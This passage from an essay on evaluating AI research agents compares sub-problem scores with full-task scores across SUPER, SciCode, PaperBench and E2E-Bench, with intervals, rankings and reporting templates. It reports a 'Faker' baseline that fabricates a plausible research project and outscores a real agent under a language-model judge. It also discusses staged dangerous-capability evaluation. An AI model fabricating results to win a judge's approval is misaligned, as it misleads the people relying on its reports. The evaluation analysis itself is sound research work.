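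The same goal text has to be true in every condition. SUPER's goal texts include which steps are complete. If the text says that the data is limited to ten examples but the agent's own state contains the whole dataset, the evaluators have given the agent false information about the very thing it should check. It is safer to state only the required result: "train on the first ten examples of each part, and report accuracy and F1".

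Grading work that starts from a faulty state raises a similar difficulty, because correct training on the wrong data still gives the wrong F1. Evaluators can record two results, one for the final values and one for whether the agent did this stage properly with what it had. Sinha and colleagues score the running total in the second way. An agent that does the stage properly but gets the final values wrong can do the work but doesn't check what it started from.

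An equal token budget can leave an agent that starts with a long history with fewer steps, if the limit, like SUPER's, counts the whole history again at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the limit is 400,000. An agent with an empty history can take 27 steps, while one that starts with 15,000 tokens of earlier conversation can take only 16. Retained conversations added about that many tokens to the longest contexts in ChainSWE's simplest configuration. Condition C would then look harder than B even if the earlier conversation did not otherwise hurt the agent's performance. A limit on the number of commands and on running time, like ChainSWE's 100 turns and 30 minutes per bug, avoids this.

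The effect of each change may also depend on the order in which the changes are made. Removing the goal text could hurt performance only slightly in a prepared state, where one thing is left to fix, but much more in an untidy one. Evaluators who can run one more condition could combine the expert's files with the full request, which would test whether the agent can find the missing part when everything else is right.

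These tests don't have to cost much more than the usual evaluation. In ChainSWE's simplest configuration, GPT-5.5 cost about $6.00 per chain when it started from prepared states and $5.60 when it continued from its own. The full runs are the larger expense, but a benchmark that reports a full-task score needs them anyway.

Evaluators should publish the exact prompt for every condition and mark where it reveals which steps are finished, what comes next, or what is wrong and where. Running a sample of items with and without the diagnosis in the goal text would show how much of the sub-problem score depends on it.

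## Reporting the scores and deciding what they support

A developer who has changed an agent's editing tool can learn more from the agent's sub-problem score than from its full-task score, but a laboratory that wants to hand whole experiments over to an agent needs the full-task score. Both scores come from the same source tasks, so it is easy to quote whichever sounds better.

### Improving an agent

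Sub-problem scores suit everyday development because they can rise when an agent gets better at a single step. The developer runs the old and new versions on the same items and reports the difference in scores with a clustered standard error. A gain is a good reason to run the full tasks, but it doesn't predict how the agent will score on them.

Bogin and colleagues tested retries, which improved scores on sub-problems but might not help on full tasks. Their agent tries again only if an attempt ends without an answer, and each of its three attempts gets a third of the token budget. On sub-problems, each attempt got about 133,000 tokens, and retrying raised the score by 3.8 points. On a full task, each attempt would get 200,000 tokens, although the expert's solution is more than four times as long as for a sub-problem. The agent might therefore run out of tokens on all three attempts at a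 task it could have finished in one attempt with the whole budget. Bogin and colleagues report the effect of retries only for sub-problems, so it is unknown whether they help on full tasks.

Developers also need separate items for development and the final test. They should split these by source task, because an agent tuned on one GaLore item has an advantage on every other item from that repository. AstaBench (Bragg et al.) provides 50 validation tasks for development in addition to the 45 test tasks.

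### Diagnosing weaknesses

Bogin and colleagues break the sub-problem results down by type of difficulty. They don't name the agent in this breakdown, but the category scores average about 45%, which fits SWE-Agent with GPT-4o. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples, and treat the items as independent.

| Category | Items | Accuracy | 95% interval |
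|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 36 | 27% | 15% to 43% |
| Configuration | 19 | 38% | 20% to 60% |
| Goal | 38 | 43% | 29% to 59% |
| Dependencies | 30 | 54% | 37% to 70% |
| Issue | 14 | 61% | 36% to 81% |
| CPU | 11 | 73% | 43% to 90% |

The CPU score comes from about eight successes in 11 items, so the true rate could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent. The order of neighbouring categories means very little. For instance, the 11-point gap between dependencies and goals is smaller than its standard error. The 46-point gap between CPU and data is about three standard errors, so it is probably real.

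Bogin and colleagues conclude that agents are better at resolving a specific error message than at solving more open-ended problems. Pooling the categories tests this more fairly than comparing them one by one. The agent scored about 60% on the 55 items about CPU, issues and dependencies, and 36% on the 93 items about data, configuration and goals. The standard error of that 24-point gap is about eight points if the items are independent, and about nine if ρ is 0.3. The difference therefore looks real, although the grouping was based on the same results.

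Error messages are a less certain explanation for why three of the categories are easier. Those categories also have short solutions, averaging four to six lines, while solutions to data items average 23. Length can't be the whole explanation, because solutions to goal items average only 6.5 lines and the agent still failed most of them. The goal text may also help the agent, since it reveals most of the diagnosis in items about graphics cards.

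The agents' logs support Bogin and colleagues' explanation. Agents often didn't read the relevant code before acting. Some passed a script an invented argument, such as `n_examples=10`, and others overlooked an existing argument and tried to edit the files instead. Once they chose an approach, they kept to it until it failed. A developer could test this explanation by making the agent list each script's arguments before running it. If the explanation is right, the data and configuration scores should rise and the CPU score should hardly change.

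When the score is near 50%, a 95% confidence interval of ten points either way requires about 96 independent items. Achieving that precision in each of six categories would take nearly 600 items, and SUPER has 148. Its category scores are good enough for choosing what to investigate next, but too imprecise for tracking small changes in one category.

### Diagnosis from complete runs

Developers can also diagnose an agent without deriving sub-problems, by recording which stage each complete run reached. In the security test from *Beyond End-to-End Success*, where the agent must reuse information it found earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs. It found the information in only six and completed five of those.

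Five of the 6 runs that reached the stage succeeded, which is weak evidence by itself because the 95% interval is about 44% to 97%. A masked sub-problem would have started all 15 runs at that stage and given a narrower interval. But stage-conditional results come from states the agent reached itself, and they also show how often it gets that far. In a larger study with the same model, 205 of the 210 runs that found the information went on to succeed, which settled the question.

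That study also tested why the agent failed to find the information. In matched runs, the agent received either a hint about the suspected obstacle or an uninformative message of the same length. It found the information in 83 of 87 runs (95%) with the hint and in 57 of 87 (66%) with the other message. Makers of masked sub-problems could use the same design to measure how much a goal text helps the agent by revealing the diagnosis. They would compare scores under the usual text with scores under a text of equal length that omits the diagnosis, so that length couldn't explain any difference.

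When *Beyond End-to-End Success* repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the hint had the opposite effect, and finding the information no longer reliably predicted success. A diagnosis can therefore become outdated when the model changes. SUPER's category results are for a model from 2024, so they don't establish that current agents still find data loaders harder than graphics-card calls.

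### What a rubric adds

A rubric takes partial credit further. PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers and grades them against a tree of requirements. A judge marks each requirement at the ends of the branches as met or not, and each branch gets the weighted average of the marks below it:

score of a branch = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weight

A run's score depends heavily on how the checks are weighted. The GaLore run that left the data uncut passed two of the four checks, installation and training, so it scores 50% with equal weights. It scores 30% if the weights are 1 for installation, 2 for data, 2 for training and 5 for the right F1 score.

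*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an early-2025 result in which the best agent scored 27% on paper replication and people scored 41% on a matched subset. Both numbers are rubric scores rather than shares of papers replicated. An agent could score 27% by fully replicating about a quarter of the papers or by doing about a quarter of the work on every one. The paper found no later results for this test, so the comparison is weak evidence about current agents.

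One long run can be marked on hundreds of requirements without anyone building a prepared state for each. But each requirement has to be judged, often by a language model. Bragg and colleagues use such judges in E2E-Bench, where an agent carries out a small research project and hands in a report, code and other files. One of their baselines, Faker, makes up a plausible project instead of doing the research. It scored 39.2%, while ReAct with GPT-5 scored 30.0%. The difference is within the margins of error, but an agent that invents its results should score far below one that runs experiments. Ai2 has since switched to a newer judge that penalises fabricated results more reliably.

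A masked sub-problem with a gold output is much harder to pass by writing convincingly, because the agent has to report the right number. Rubrics suit work with no single right answer, such as a research report, while sub-problems suit steps whose result a program can check. With either method, the average score can be high even when the agent finishes few tasks. On the harder version of E2E-Bench, Ai2's best agent often completed 60–70% of the steps but finished only 3% of the tasks perfectly.

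### Ranking agents

The nine combinations of agent and model rank in much the same order on SUPER's two sets. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is about 0.85. The agreement depends heavily on GPT-4o, whose three combinations take the top three places on both sets. Among the other six, the correlation is only about 0.47.

Four of the 36 pairs of agents rank in opposite order on the full tasks and the sub-problems. ReAct-SUPER with Llama 3.1 70B beats both GPT-4o mini agents on the full tasks, but both beat it on the sub-problems. SWE-Agent does better with Llama than with GPT-4o mini on the full tasks, but worse on the sub-problems. With Mixtral, ReAct-SUPER beats SWE-Agent on the full tasks but loses to it on the sub-problems. The full-task gap in each reversal is at most 2.8 points, or little more than one task, so all four could be luck.

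The correlation is also weaker evidence than nine independent data points would be, because the nine combinations use only four models. If we average the scores for each model, the two sets give the same order except that GPT-4o mini and Llama swap places. Two random orderings of four models would agree at least this well one time in six. SUPER's results are therefore consistent with sub-problems ranking agents correctly, but they don't establish that sub-problems do so.

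The results are even weaker evidence for choosing between agent designs. The two sets favour the same design for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama, but different designs for Mixtral. Agreement in at least three of four cases would happen by chance about 31% of the time.

A comparison of more models on SciCode shows that faulty items can make two rankings disagree. Hu and colleagues ran twelve models on the original benchmark and on their corrected version. The rank correlation between single-step and whole-problem scores is about 0.55 on the original and about 0.83 on the corrected version. On the original, Seed 2.1 Pro ranks first on whole problems but eighth on steps. Some of the change may be noise, because most of the scores come from single runs and Seed's lead on the original was one problem out of 64. Still, anyone who finds that two scores rank agents differently should check for faulty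 items before attributing the difference to how agents handle long tasks.

Some disagreements may be real. In Ai2's results from April 2026, GPT-5.5 led in coding and data analysis, while Claude Opus 4.7 led in complete research projects. Those categories contain different tasks, and a Claude model judged the complete projects, so this isn't a clean test either. But a buyer who wanted a model for complete projects and read only the coding scores would have chosen GPT-5.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.7.

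When the agents finish a reasonable share of the full tasks, a ranking for people who want full tasks done should be based on the full-task score. When nearly all the agents score zero on the full tasks, the sub-problem score may be the only one that separates them, and the ranking should carry a label such as "ranked on single steps from prepared states".

### Claiming that a system can do the job

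A claim about whole jobs needs a full-task score. Bragg and colleagues put only SUPER's full tasks in AstaBench, which is the right set for such claims. Their best result, 41.1% for ReAct with GPT-5, has a 95% interval of ±12.9 points, so the agent's score on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. Because SUPER gives partial credit, 41.1% isn't necessarily the share of tasks the agent completed.

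That record dates from 2025, and agents can probably do better now, but Ai2's April 2026 update gives no separate figure for SUPER.

A full-task score describes a whole system, including the program that runs the model. GPT-5 scored 41.1% in a plain ReAct loop but 3.6% in Smolagents Coder, another general-purpose agent. The lower score is very weak evidence that GPT-5 can't run research code. On another benchmark, according to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code than in the set-up the organisers had been using, especially after they corrected some grading errors by hand. The organisers then declared the benchmark solved. A high full-task score can support the claim that a particular system does the job, but a low one may only mean that nobody has yet built a good enough agent around the model.

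The claim should also include cost. In AstaBench, ReAct with GPT-5-mini scored 34.6% on SUPER at about 11 cents a task, while GPT-5 cost 59 cents. With 45 tasks, the 6.5-point difference in scores could be chance, but the difference in cost is much clearer.

### How SciCode's headline score changes

Readers can get opposite impressions of SciCode, a benchmark by Tian and colleagues, depending on which source they read. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts only the share of sub-problems that models solve, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best scores on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard were about 60% in July 2026. The top score on Princeton University's SciCode leaderboard is 9.23%, or six of the 65 whole problems.

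Part of that gap is age, since Princeton's organisers have paused their updates and the newest model they list is from October 2025. It is safer to compare scores for one model from one study. Hu and colleagues measured Claude Fable 5 at 59.2% on steps and 23.4% on whole problems, both on the original benchmark. Their results for Gemini 3.5 Flash show how much the other choices matter:

| Version of SciCode | Background text | Sub-problems solved | Whole problems solved |
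|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Included | 57.5% | 17.2% |
| Corrected | Included | 97.2% | 87.5% |
| Corrected | Left out | 80.5% | 51.6% |

All six numbers are accurate scores for the same model, but quoting only 97.2% would make scientific coding sound solved, and quoting only 17.2% would make it sound hopeless. The last row is closest to how a scientist would use the model because it leaves out the expert's explanation, though the prompts still divide each problem into steps. GPT-5.6 Sol has the best score on the corrected version, solving 98.3% of sub-problems and 92.2% of whole problems with the background included. When scores are this high, the choice between counting steps and counting whole problems matters much less.

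The background text can help even when it contains nothing new. In a fluid-flow simulation problem, the request specified an unusual form of the equations, but all three models that Hu and colleagues examined used the textbook form instead. They used the specified form when the background repeated it at the step where they needed it. A list of the information a test gives the model should therefore include reminders as well as new facts.

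Berkeley Lab's *About SciCode* discloses such a choice well. It states that the laboratory runs the benchmark with the background included, that this isn't the standard setting, and that the aim is to give small models a better chance by relying less on their knowledge of scientific concepts. A reader who wants to know whether a model can work without the background can then look elsewhere.

### Judging whether a dangerous capability is near

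When the full task is harmful, evaluators need both the full-task score and the sub-problem score, because the full-task score can stay near zero and then rise quickly. Suppose a task has eight equally difficult stages on a single path. As the success rate per stage goes from 60% to 75% to 90%, the full-task success rate predicted by multiplying the stage rates goes from 1.7% to 10% to 43%. At 60% per stage, the full-task score would give little warning, even though the agent could already do most of the stages.

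An average over stages can hide one that the agent almost always fails. If an agent passes seven stages 95% of the time and the eighth 5% of the time, its average is 84%, but its predicted success on the full task is only about 3.5%. If a person did the eighth stage, the agent's predicted chance of completing the other seven would be about 70%. Evaluators should therefore publish the score for each stage and say which stages a person with modest skills could do. Starting the agent from a prepared state is a fairly realistic test here, since someone misusing an agent may well do part of the work for it.

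In the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the hint raised success on the whole task from 64% to 94%, although the agent still had to find the information and complete every later step. If a capability looks absent, evaluators can therefore check whether a short hint would change the result. They should also try the strongest agent set-up they can build, given how differently GPT-5 performed in two ordinary ones.

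Low scores need more cautious interpretation than high ones. Predicting full-task success by multiplying sub-problem scores can miss successes that come by another route, and a record with no successes supports only an upper bound on the success rate. A single verified success on a representative full task shows that the capability exists, whatever the sub-problem scores are.

### A report that covers these uses

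The same short report can serve all of these readers if it lists the two scores separately and states the conditions under which each was measured. The example below is for SWE-Agent with GPT-4o and uses what Bogin and colleagues published, along with the error estimates derived earlier.

| Entry | Sub-problems | Full tasks |
|---|---|---|
| System | SWE-Agent adapted to SUPER, GPT-4o version of August 2024 | The same |
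| Score | 46.1% | 16.3% |
| Items and sources | 152 items from 45 source tasks | 45 tasks |
| Runs | One per item | Three per task |
| 95% interval for similar tasks | About ±10 points, assuming ρ = 0.3 | At most about ±11 points |
| Share solved completely | Not reported | Not reported |
| Budget | 400,000 input tokens, 30 minutes of execution | 600,000 input tokens, 30 minutes of execution |
| Starting state | The expert's, with the prefix already run | Nothing done |
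| Information revealed | Which steps are finished, what remains, often the fault | The request and its settings |
| Predicted full-task success | Not reliable from the published averages | 16.3% observed, including partial credit |
| Possible exposure | Source tasks and agents' runs are public | The same |

A report on a newer agent should add the cost per item, the results by category with their intervals, and whether the developer trained or tuned the agent on any of the source tasks. If the evaluators changed the goal texts or corrected any gold outputs, they should give the benchmark a new version number, because old and new scores are no longer comparable.

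The missing entries in the table can be calculated from the published runs. Predicted full-task success is the share of source tasks in which the agent solved every sub-problem completely. Observed full-task success is the share of full tasks in which every reported value was right, averaged over the three runs. The comparison would still need a note on which steps the sub-problems repeat and which they leave out.
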